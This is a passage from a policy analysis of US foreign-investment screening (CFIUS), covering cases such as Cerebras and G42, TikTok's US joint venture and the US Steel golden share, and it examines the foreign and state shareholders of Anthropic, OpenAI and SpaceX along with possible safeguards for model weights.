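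A case can end without an order, as happened with Rain AI, a California start-up that designed chips modeled on the brain. Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for the company in 2022. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had invested earlier. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that Prosperity7 had sold its shares to a Silicon Valley investment firm after a CFIUS review. The government published no findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was concerned about Saudi Arabia itself, the fund's links to China or the technology.

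More is known about Cerebras, a Californian company that makes very large AI chips, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had agreed to buy $335 million of its shares. The companies filed a notice with CFIUS, then changed the deal to non-voting shares and withdrew the notice, according to NBC Miami. Cerebras argued that the deal no longer needed review, but it did not announce that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS until March 31, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). That was about six months after it had disclosed the filing.

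Giving up votes did not end the review quickly. G42 was also the source of more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue, and a customer that large has influence even without votes. US officials also worried that Middle Eastern companies might give China access to advanced American AI technology, according to Reuters reporting in Dunya News' *AI chip firm Cerebras set to file for US IPO after delay*. The review delayed the share listing, and Cerebras withdrew its first attempt to list later in 2025. By December, G42 was no longer on Cerebras's list of investors but was still its biggest customer, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). No public order required G42 to leave as an investor. Cerebras filed publicly for a listing again in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026).

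A frontier lab could face a similar problem if a Gulf state became a shareholder and was also a major customer or supplied the data centers where the lab trains its models. Cerebras kept its customer and received clearance, so the case does not show that CFIUS rejects Gulf investment. But the delay itself was expensive, and a lab with other offers of funding might have dropped the investor sooner.

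Trump's two most recent orders concerned older and much smaller deals. On July 8, 2025, he undid Hong Kong-based Suirui International's purchase of Jupiter Systems, a US maker of video display systems. The deal dated from February 2020, according to Holland & Knight's *Suirui International Ordered to Divest from Jupiter Systems*. Paul Weiss' *Executive Order Requires Chinese Owners to Divest From US Technology Company* reports that Suirui had 120 days to sell everything, including source code and customer contracts, and that the order immediately restricted its access to sensitive information.

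When Suirui did not sell in time, the Justice Department sued it and Jupiter. This was the first time the government had gone to court to enforce a presidential divestment order. In *Navigating the evolving U.S. national security investment landscape* (2026), A&O Shearman expects the authorities to litigate more often. The suit shows a weakness of intervening late, since the government was still trying to separate the companies six years after the purchase.

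The HieFo order of January 2026 concerned optical chips and a factory that had cost only $2.92 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026). HieFo had closed the purchase in April 2024 without filing with CFIUS. The order gave it 180 days to sell, with a possible extension, according to Hogan Lovells' *US forces divestment by Chinese-owned chip manufacturer*. The case shows that the president can force the sale of a small acquisition almost two years after it closed. That could matter to AI start-ups that took small sums from Chinese investors before they had valuable technology, provided CFIUS could review the original stake.

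### Did the 2018 law reduce foreign funding?

The annual counts cannot show whether the 2018 reform drove foreign investors away from US technology companies. Filings rose from 249 in 2018 to 440 in 2022, but the reform created declarations and made some filings mandatory, so more filings did not necessarily mean more investment. Paul Weiss attributes the later ups and downs mostly to the global market for mergers and acquisitions. The counts also leave out deals abandoned before anyone files with CFIUS, such as when a founder turns down a foreign fund because a review would take too long.

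In 2025 CFIUS handled 166 filings that involved US companies with critical technologies. Investors from Japan accounted for 20, France for 16, Israel for 15, Germany for 13 and China for eight. Chinese investors filed 33 notices across all sectors, so most of their filings involved companies without critical technologies.

The 2018 law probably played some part in keeping Chinese money out of sensitive companies, but China had already tightened its limits on capital leaving the country before the law passed, and American founders had other reasons to refuse Chinese money, such as the hope of winning government contracts. To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need to compare start-ups in the covered technologies with similar start-ups outside them, before and after the main rules took effect in February 2020. They would also need to check whether American investors replaced the foreign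 money, because a start-up loses little if it finds a replacement on the same terms but may have to sell itself or close if it finds none.

Even the results of a good study of start-ups might not apply well to the leading labs. A start-up with few offers may accept whatever terms an investor wants, while a lab that many investors want to fund can insist on passive stakes and avoid a review. Screening may therefore change the rights that foreigners receive in such a lab more than the amount they invest.

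Foreign investment in the United States has continued. Saudi investors alone made ten acquisitions of US companies in 2025, worth at least $58.5 billion, and that figure excludes most minority stakes. The total does not show whether smaller technology companies found it harder to raise money abroad.

### Faster reviews for known investors

In a February 2025 memorandum, the America First Investment Policy, President Trump promised quicker reviews for investors from allied and partner countries and tighter limits on those linked to adversaries. Phillips Lytle (2025) lists the adversaries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the Venezuelan government of the time. To get the faster reviews, investors from allied and partner countries must also "avoid partnering" with adversaries. In *Trump's America First Investment Policy* (2025), Debevoise & Plimpton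 thought this condition might lead firms to cut back their Chinese investments.

The Treasury is putting the faster path into practice through the Known Investor Program. Investors who join will give CFIUS detailed information about their ownership, management and other holdings before they have a deal to file, so that CFIUS can spend less time finding out who they are when they do file. Under the criteria that the Treasury proposed in February 2026, an investor must have filed at least three distinct transactions in the past three years and expect to file another within 12 months. CFIUS must have cleared at least one of those transactions, or have been unable to reach a conclusion on a declaration for one of them.

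The criteria have no list of approved countries, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) observed, but many of them concern ties to adversaries. An investor would be ineligible if any of the following applied:

- its headquarters, or its parent's, is in an adversary country
- an adversary government holds more than 10% of it or can appoint a director
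- any of its directors or officers is a national of an adversary country or mainly lives in one
- it knowingly uses equipment from companies on certain US restricted lists.

The last two conditions are strict. A Singaporean fund with one Chinese citizen on its board would fail, even if that director had lived in London for decades. A Gulf fund whose offices use Huawei network equipment would also fail, because Huawei is on one of the lists. Emirati investors file often enough to meet the first condition, but their business ties with China could still disqualify them. A fund making its first US investment would not qualify, however close its government is to the US government.

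Members would still go through the normal review, since CFIUS says the program will not change its jurisdiction or the statutory process. They therefore gain less than excepted investors from countries such as Britain. CSIS points out that knowing the investor in advance helps only with the threat part of the analysis. CFIUS would still have to study the US business each time. For a stake in a frontier lab, studying the business is likely to be the harder part, so the time saved could be small. Some investors told the Treasury that the benefits were too unclear to justify the extra disclosure, and suggested lower filing costs or a presumption of reduced risk.

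The program has been in a pilot stage since 2025, with a small group of frequent filers whose names are confidential. In September 2026 a US official expected the full version to start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). In a strategy published in August 2026, the administration said it would work with Congress to expand CFIUS's jurisdiction over critical technologies and to monitor certain high-risk investments in new operations, which CFIUS cannot currently review.

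## Conditions attached to approved deals

CFIUS can clear a foreign stake in a lab on binding conditions, rather than clearing it outright or asking the President to stop it. The investor and the US company accept these conditions in a mitigation agreement, officially called a national security agreement. If they break the conditions, CFIUS can fine them and sometimes reopen its review of the deal.

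### How an agreement is made

CFIUS can seek conditions only after it has done a risk analysis and found that the transaction itself creates a risk. It then proposes terms to the parties. Rules in force since December 2024 give them three business days to reply, unless CFIUS allows more time. Many parties withdraw their notice to gain more time.

Before signing an agreement, CFIUS must be satisfied that the terms are likely to work and that officials can check compliance and enforce them. This favors simple exclusions over promises about behavior. In the example of the sovereign wealth fund, CFIUS could easily check whether the fund's board observer left the room before a technical discussion began, but it would have no good way to check whether the observer kept a promise not to pass on technical information.

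CFIUS can also impose conditions without the parties' consent, including interim ones while it reviews the deal. Since 2019, the Treasury and at least one other agency have jointly monitored each new agreement.

In its annual report, CFIUS lists the kinds of terms it used in 2025. The main ones are:

| Term | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Limits on sharing technology, trade secrets and technical information | The investor learns how to copy the product |
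| Separate computer networks | The investor's staff reach protected files through a shared system |
| A security director or officer whom the government approves, usually a US citizen | The foreign owner sets security policy or hides a breach |
| A proxy agreement or voting trust | The investor uses its votes to change protected decisions |
| Third-party monitors and auditors | The government has to take the company's word |
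| Government consent before data moves to a new location | Data ends up where a foreign government can demand it |
| Limits on who may fill certain posts, supply certain products or visit | Someone acting for the investor gets in by another route |
| Guaranteed supply to the US government | A new owner stops serving the government |
| Government consent before the investor buys more shares or rights | A small stake grows into control |

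Many of these terms depend on one another. For instance, a security director who cannot see the network logs knows only what the staff choose to report.

### Monitoring and penalties

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, eight fewer than a year earlier. During the year it ended 23 and materially changed four. It adopted new measures for 25 notices, and in 15 cases these were agreements that let the deal go ahead. Most of the others temporarily protected the US business while a review continued or the investor withdrew.

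Companies do much of the routine work. They write compliance policies, train staff and send periodic reports, and they must report suspected violations. Officials visit to interview executives and ordinary employees, inspect records and test the controls on buildings and computer systems. They made 79 visits in 2024 and 40 in 2025, when there was about one visit for every six agreements. Paul Weiss thinks the government shutdowns probably explain the fall.

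CFIUS lists nine fines since 2018, worth up to about $91 million in total, and announced no new ones for 2025. T-Mobile, a US phone company majority-owned by Deutsche Telekom of Germany, accounts for $60 million of the total. It signed an agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the government's investigation. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

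T-Mobile blamed technical problems during its integration of Sprint. It said the problems affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests and that the data never left the law enforcement community, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024). Nothing CFIUS has published suggests that Deutsche Telekom took the data. The fine came about three years after the violations and was less than 0.1% of T-Mobile's annual revenue.

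Two smaller cases from 2024 are more worrying for labs. In one, a company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders had all its independent directors removed, which left the post of security director vacant and the board's security committee defunct. In the other, the parties had promised to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the deal closed, but did not do so properly. They agreed to pay $18 million, part of which CFIUS could waive, and the foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary. If the assets had been model weights, the buyer could have kept a copy after the sale.

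The maximum fines are much higher for agreements signed since late December 2024. A party that breaks a material term can now owe up to the greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction and the value of its interest in the US business. If the fund in the example broke an agreement covering its $12 billion stake, the maximum would be at least $12 billion. CFIUS can also start a new review, seek a court order or require the violator to file its future deals for up to five years. For minor first violations, it often only sends a letter.

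### TikTok's US joint venture

Most mitigation agreements are secret, but much is public about the conditions on TikTok, ByteDance's video app. President Trump's 2020 order required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. Under the order, CFIUS could approve or reject a buyer, require an audit to confirm that ByteDance had destroyed its US user data, and receive weekly progress reports, according to *CFIUS Review Culminates in Order Directing ByteDance, Ltd. to Divest TikTok*, by the law firm Crowell.

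Instead of selling TikTok's US business, ByteDance proposed Project Texas, under which it would store US user data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code. Congress was not satisfied, and in 2024 it passed a law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control. Any sale also had to end the "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the US app, including cooperation on the algorithm that chooses which videos people see.

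In *Executive Order 14352*, Trump (2025) found that a proposed joint venture met this test, and the venture began operating in January 2026. It largely follows Project Texas, according to Fortune (2026), except that ByteDance no longer owns most of the US business. Three investors hold 15% each: the US investment firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that has also invested in leading US labs. ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Affiliates of its existing investors were to receive 30.1%, according to a company memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, so they and ByteDance would together hold half the venture.

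ByteDance's share is just under 20% because the 2024 law treats a 20% stake held by investors from an adversary country as control. CFIUS's test for control has no such cutoff.

Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists the seven board members, most of whom are American. Silver Lake, Oracle, MGX and the trading firm Susquehanna each have an executive on the board, and another director advises the investment firm TPG. An independent director chairs the security committee, which also includes the MGX executive. The remaining director is Shou Chew, TikTok's global chief executive.

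The venture stores US user data in Oracle's cloud, controls content moderation and retrains the algorithm on US data. TikTok's global business still runs advertising, online shopping and the connections that let Americans see foreign videos. Oracle also owns part of the venture and helps it check the source code. CFIUS often requires companies to prevent or disclose conflicts of interest among their monitors, and Oracle appears to have one, because a serious security finding could cost it money as a shareholder.

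Trump's order seems to address that problem. It provides for a CFIUS agreement that would give some of the investors a financial reason to comply. The 2020 prohibition stays in force until CFIUS signs that agreement. The venture's announcement does not mention such an agreement.

Critics doubt that the two businesses are really separate. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the 2024 law, wrote to the venture that ByteDance still licenses the algorithm to it. He cited a Justice Department official's court declaration that TikTok had about two billion lines of code and that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. He argued that even then, reviewers might not be able to tell ordinary ranking code from subtle manipulation. He also warned that ByteDance could disguise a malicious change as an urgent security fix, and the venture would have to install it quickly or leave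 users exposed during a long review. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also thought the deal left possible backdoors unresolved (FDD (2026)).

The history of Project Texas supports some of this doubt. TikTok's separate US unit had its own version of the company's chat system, hosted by Oracle. But former employees told Fortune (2024) that the team rarely used it because colleagues elsewhere could not, and instead used a version that ByteDance controlled in China. Investors in rival companies allege in a lawsuit over the joint venture that ByteDance can still take data from American users (*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, 2026).

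The administration disagrees. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded in July that ByteDance's stake was not controlling and that the venture was independent, so a separate ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applied. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) allowed the app back on those devices in August. For the facts about data and code, the opinion relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel, which is thin evidence of technical separation. The new ownership limits ByteDance's power to give orders, but the venture still depends on software that ByteDance wrote.

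### The US Steel golden share

A government can also take veto rights. President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying US Steel in January 2025, but Trump ordered a new review and let the $14.9 billion deal go ahead in June. The companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a golden share, which lets it veto named decisions. Nippon Steel owns all the ordinary shares.

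According to the companies, US Steel needs the government's consent to:

- reduce, cancel or delay about $11 billion of investment promised by 2028
- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- move its legal home, production or jobs out of the United States
- make major acquisitions of competing US businesses
- take certain decisions on closing or idling US plants, on trade and labor, and on buying materials abroad.

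While Trump is President, he or someone he designates exercises these rights. They then pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments. The government also appoints one independent director, and the chief executive and most of the board must be US citizens.

The administration soon used its position. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to the Wall Street Journal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would block the plan, and US Steel dropped it.

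A golden share in a lab could cover where it trains its models, whether it sells abroad or which military uses it forbids. Anthropic and the Department of War fought over the last of these. With a golden share, the department might have vetoed Anthropic's restrictions without a procurement law. A lab that accepts foreign money on such terms could therefore lose more freedom to its own government than to the investor.

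### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, the Abu Dhabi company from the Cerebras case. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. CFIUS had no role, since an American company was buying into a foreign one, although some accounts treat the security terms as a CFIUS deal.

The terms are in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between Microsoft and G42. The companies consulted the US and Emirati governments closely and gave them assurances. The agreement covers cybersecurity, physical security, export rules, checks on customers and responsible use of AI. The New York Times reported that G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke the agreement.

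The US government's main leverage was its control over the export licenses Microsoft needed to ship advanced chips to the Emirates. Officials could withhold licenses if they disliked the safeguards, but they could not fine G42 under the screening law. Microsoft would have to decide whether to start a costly dispute with a company it partly owned.

Reuters also reported in May 2024 that a later phase of the partnership might involve moving model weights to the Emirates. One option was a "vault within a vault", a separate area inside a data center with its own entry restrictions. This safeguard would also suit a lab agreement, because it limits physical access by the people who own or run the building.

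### Extra rules for companies with classified contracts

For most contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency applies a separate test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It chooses among several instruments depending on how much power the foreign investor has.

| Instrument | Usual situation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor cannot appoint a director | The company formally excludes the investor from classified information |
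| Security control agreement | The investor can appoint a director but does not control the company | At least one outside director, a US citizen whom the government approves, joins the board |
| Special security agreement | The investor controls the company | Outside directors must outnumber the investor's representatives, and access to the most sensitive information may need special approval |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The investor controls the company | US citizens with clearances vote the shares, and the investor keeps the profits and a say in a few basic matters, such as selling the company |

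Companies with security agreements or proxy boards also need a government security committee made up of directors and officers with security clearances, and they need rules on visits and communications with the foreign owner.

If the fund appointed a director to a lab with classified contracts, the lab might need a security control agreement in addition to meeting CFIUS's conditions. Such agreements fall under FOCI rules, which mainly protect classified information, while a lab's weights and training methods are usually commercial secrets. A proxy board would take away the investor's votes, but the lab would still need separate limits on access to its research.

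### What an agreement for a lab would need to cover

Suppose now that the fund holds 25% of the lab's votes and can appoint one director. CFIUS might start with terms like these:

1. **Weights.** Nobody who works for the fund may hold or copy the weights of an unreleased or closed model. The lab keeps them on listed systems, limits how fast data can leave those systems, and requires two approved employees to authorize any transfer.
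2. **Training code and methods.** The fund receives only financial and general business information. The lab keeps its code, training data and experimental results on a network that the fund's staff cannot reach.
3. **Research staff.** The fund sends no engineers to work at the lab and does not hire the lab's researchers for a fixed period. A security officer approves visits and keeps a record of technical meetings.
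4. **Computing sites.** The lab trains and stores protected models only at listed sites. It needs government consent to add a site, and the fund's affiliates may not run one without physical separation and independent guards.
5. **Release decisions.** The fund's director takes no part in decisions about release, testing, safeguards or service to the US government. The lab tells the government if the fund tries to influence them.

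These terms adapt measures in CFIUS's risk matrix, which also includes source code reviews, vetting of suppliers and guaranteed supply. They should work reasonably well against a fund that wants a return and would lose a great deal by cheating, but much less well against a state that wants the technology more than the shares.

Model weights are the hardest asset for these conditions to protect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in less than 15 minutes. By comparison, the violations at T-Mobile went on for about ten months. An annual audit might show how weights had left the lab, but by then the new holder could have made more copies.

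CFIUS could order the fund to delete the weights, and an auditor could confirm that a known copy was gone, but nobody could prove it was the only copy. The agreement would not bind a third party that received the weights. The damage from a leaked copy shrinks as better models appear, but most of the money and effort should go into preventing copying, with alerts that reach the monitor within minutes.

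Another reason training methods are difficult to contain is that researchers carry them in their heads. The fund can promise not to recruit them, but a researcher may still leave for another company with ties to the same state. Restrictions on contact between teams also have to let people do their jobs. If the fund's affiliate runs a data center, its engineers and the lab's will need to discuss faults and software. Without a convenient, supervised channel, they will probably find an unsupervised one, as TikTok's US staff did.

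Rules on release decisions need similar care. If the government had to approve every update, urgent security fixes would wait and the lab would fall behind. It makes more sense to keep the investor out of release decisions and leave them to the lab. A monitor can read minutes and check who voted, but would find it much harder to tell whether someone had tampered with a model, because the learned behavior is in the weights and a review of the source code may miss it.

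### Could an agreement carry safety duties?

The statute lets CFIUS impose conditions only to reduce a national security risk "that arises as a result of the covered transaction". This limit is a serious obstacle to using agreements for general AI safety. If a lab already tests its models poorly, a passive foreign shareholder does not make the testing worse, so CFIUS could not properly use the investment to demand better tests.

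CFIUS has more freedom to set conditions when the investor gains influence over the lab. If the investor could press for an early release, CFIUS could require the lab to keep its existing tests and let only independent directors weaken them. The matrix already includes requirements to maintain existing design, development and production processes. CFIUS could also demand strong security for the model weights, because the investor might try to take them or help someone else do so. This would also benefit the public by making the weights harder for anyone to steal.

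A duty to protect children from harmful chatbot conversations would be much harder to connect to the investor. A duty to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be easier to justify, since the harm clearly concerns national security. But a passive fund's 3% stake in the lab would not make the model more dangerous. Justifying the duty would require showing how the fund could change the model, its safeguards or its users.

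The US Steel terms suggest that the legal limit may be looser in practice. They cover the company's name and the location of its headquarters, which have little obvious connection to a threat from Nippon Steel. The promises about plants and production are easier to justify, because the statute directs CFIUS to consider domestic production for defense. Nippon Steel wanted the deal and accepted the terms, so no court decided whether the government could have imposed them. A lab desperate for money might likewise accept safety duties.

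That would still be a poor basis for safety policy. The duties would apply only to labs with foreign investors in reviewable deals, and a lab might escape them by raising money from American investors or keeping foreign stakes passive. CFIUS also keeps most agreements confidential, so outside researchers could not check what a lab had promised or whether it had complied. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 could cover responsible AI more freely because it was a contract outside CFIUS. Congress would need to pass an ordinary safety law to impose duties that should apply to every lab.

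### The 2025 policy against open-ended agreements

In his February 2025 investment policy, President Trump told CFIUS to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements. He wanted agreements to require concrete actions that companies could finish within a set time. For a lab, these might include separating its networks, ending a foreign partner's technical access or converting the investor's shares to non-voting stock.

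The policy has sensible reasons. Companies may have to keep paying for monitoring long after the original concern has passed, and uncertain costs can deter investors from friendly countries. Officials also have limited time, as the small number of site visits shows, and old agreements may distract them from more dangerous ones. A one-time change is usually easier to check than years of good behavior. Paul Weiss sees the 23 terminations in 2025, compared with only four material changes, as consistent with this approach.

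A foreign investor remains a risk for as long as it has access to a lab. The lab keeps training new models and hiring new people, so separating the networks once will not protect everything it later builds. If obligations end on a known date, a patient investor can wait for them to expire. CFIUS may also be less willing to approve a deal if it cannot monitor the investor afterwards, and might then ask the President to block investments that it could have allowed under long-term conditions.

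The policy's effect on new agreements is uncertain. Fenwick saw little change in CFIUS's practice overall and notes that every agreement that took effect in 2025 had a compliance plan. The administration's most prominent deals also do not follow the policy closely. The US Steel golden share has no end date, and the TikTok venture requires continuing checks on software and data.

Most foreign funds could satisfy the policy most simply by giving up votes and technical access at the start. If an investor needs continuing access, CFIUS could end each obligation when the risk it addresses ends, rather than on a fixed date. For example, limits on access to a model's weights could end when the lab publishes the weights, while limits on board decisions would last until the investor sold its shares or gave up its seat.

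## Foreign and state shareholders in the leading US labs

Foreign states own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's lab xAI in February 2026. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in all three. But at each company, either a body with a public mission or the founders choose most or all of the directors, and the foreign shareholders cannot outvote them.

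| Company | Who chooses the board | Known foreign investors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders' special share decides the other three | MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority, GIC (Singapore's state fund), a unit of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | SoftBank (Japan), MGX |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with about 82% of the votes | MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority, Humain (a Saudi state company) |

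Most of these investors have announced which funding rounds they joined but not what percentage of the company they own.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
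| A | The public, investment funds, the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
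| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

Shareholders elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors in the general vote, according to Future Shock's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. Its members include Ben Bernanke, who used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Existing trustees appoint new ones, so no investor can buy the right to name a trustee.

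Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

Without the Class F share, the founders would be far from a voting majority. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they hold roughly 13% of the outstanding stock, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They could then own less than 3% of the company and still decide every general vote. An American pension fund or a foreign state that bought the donated shares would not gain any of that control.

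MGX has not said how much of Anthropic it owns, but its reported gain implies a rough minimum. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that the fund told Bloomberg it had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the closing price of $97.17 on the first day of trading. The stake must be worth at least that much, which is around 1.5% of Anthropic's outstanding shares. If MGX paid half the closing price on average, it owns about 3%.

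Such a stake carries very little voting power. MGX bought some of its shares in the public offering, so those are Class A. Each 1% of the Class A stock carries about 0.5% of the general vote, and the founders hold enough votes to decide the outcome.

That could change in two situations. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. The share also disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their company for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors on their own, and a foreign fund's votes would count for about twice as much as before. The fund would gain influence without buying anything, and it is unclear whether CFIUS would have a transaction to review. The trust would keep its board majority because its share has no expiration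 date.

Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are American. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all of it non-voting, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Google was also one of seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of non-voting stock in a private sale alongside the listing. The only foreign buyer was TSMC, through a subsidiary. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* also names the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix as participants in an earlier financing. These companies are unusual foreign shareholders because Anthropic cannot easily do without the chips their industry makes.

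A Chinese shareholder whose stake is too small for CFIUS to review could still face two other legal limits if the company gave it access to data or technology. *The China Clause*, a summary of what Anthropic told investors about China, describes a Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, that restricts and sometimes prohibits giving certain data to investors who are in China or have particular ties to it. Anthropic also warned that people of some nationalities may need authorization to see its technology or source code, even inside the United States.

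### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In an October 2025 reorganization, its operating business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' profits. At the time, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Later funding rounds diluted these stakes. The foundation controls the company through a special right to appoint and remove its directors, so it does not need more shares than Microsoft.

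SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, is the largest known foreign shareholder. It reported a stake of about 11% at the end of 2025 and committed another $30 billion in February 2026. A voting stake that large exceeds the 10% limit in the passive-stake rule, so whether SoftBank has control depends on its other rights. It cannot appoint a director while the foundation appoints all of them. Japan is not an excepted foreign state, so if SoftBank received technical information or an observer's seat, CFIUS could review the stake without showing that SoftBank has control.

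MGX's stake is harder to judge. The fund co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in 2026, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, but Varghese does not say how much of the money came from MGX. MGX's directors noted at an October meeting that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for possible listings. Anthropic has since listed. If OpenAI does too, its prospectus should show its largest shareholders and their rights.

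### xAI's investors become SpaceX shareholders

SpaceX has a more traditional structure, with one person in control. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the company's June listing. Class A shares, which the public bought, carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten and their holders elect a majority of the board. Musk's Class B shares alone accounted for 81.1% of the total vote.

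Several foreign states became SpaceX shareholders by backing xAI before the two companies merged. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced in February that it had invested $3 billion. The merger converted these investors' xAI shares into SpaceX shares. At the values reported at the time, xAI made up about a fifth of the combined company, so an investor with 1% of xAI ended up with about 0.2% of SpaceX.

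The foreign investors now owned a smaller percentage of a company with more sensitive secrets. SpaceX has government contracts that require facility security clearances, which subject it to the FOCI test of foreign ownership. It warned investors that it could lose classified work if it lost those clearances. A foreign fund that invested in a chatbot company may therefore now matter to officials who protect classified rocket and satellite programs.

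Many institutional investors dislike SpaceX's unequal voting rights. The Council of Institutional Investors wrote to the company that voting rights should match the money shareholders have at risk, and that equal votes keep a board accountable (CII, 2026). Unequal votes are convenient for screening because no foreign buyer of ordinary shares can outvote Musk. But CFIUS has no power over the foreign interests of an American controlling shareholder, and Musk also runs Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai. If the Chinese government wanted influence over SpaceX, it might gain more by putting pressure on that factory than by buying a small stake.

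### Investors excluded before any review

In 2024 Anthropic faced an unwanted sale of its shares by the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested early in the lab and collapsed in 2022. The estate sold the larger part of its stake for a reported $884 million and later sold the rest for about $450 million. Augment puts the whole stake at roughly 8% but gives $884 million as the price for all of it.

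CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money, citing national security. Anthropic did not object to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and a Mubadala company was the largest buyer in the first sale, spending about $500 million.

The shares carried no votes. If they brought no other rights, such as access to technical information, CFIUS could not have reviewed a Saudi purchase. Its rules also did not distinguish between the two countries, since neither is an excepted foreign state. Anthropic was stricter than the law required, using its own judgment about which governments it wanted as shareholders. It may have expected a Saudi investor to make future reviews harder, or it may have worried more about its reputation, but the public record does not settle which.

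Anthropic then became more open to Gulf money. In July 2025 Wired published an internal message in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told staff that the company planned to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. He argued that the region had more than $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it.

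Amodei distinguished between selling shares and building large training clusters in the Gulf. He still opposed the clusters because he thought authoritarian governments should not control the physical supply chain of AI. He wanted investors to have a purely financial role, but acknowledged that they could still gain some soft power, because a company hoping for their money in the next round would find it harder to refuse them.

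Within two months, Qatar's fund and GIC had joined a $13 billion round. MGX then co-led a $30 billion round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and joined a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion. The financial role that Amodei described is the kind that CFIUS leaves alone. Screening doesn't fully explain that role, however, because a founder who wants to stay in charge has his own reasons to sell shares without rights.

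SpaceX's troubles with Chinese money became public through a Delaware lawsuit. In 2021 a fund manager arranged for a Chinese company to put $50 million into a vehicle that bought SpaceX shares. When the company announced the investment, SpaceX objected and the manager dropped it. ProPublica later reported testimony that other Chinese investors had bought SpaceX shares, some through offshore entities that hid the source of the money.

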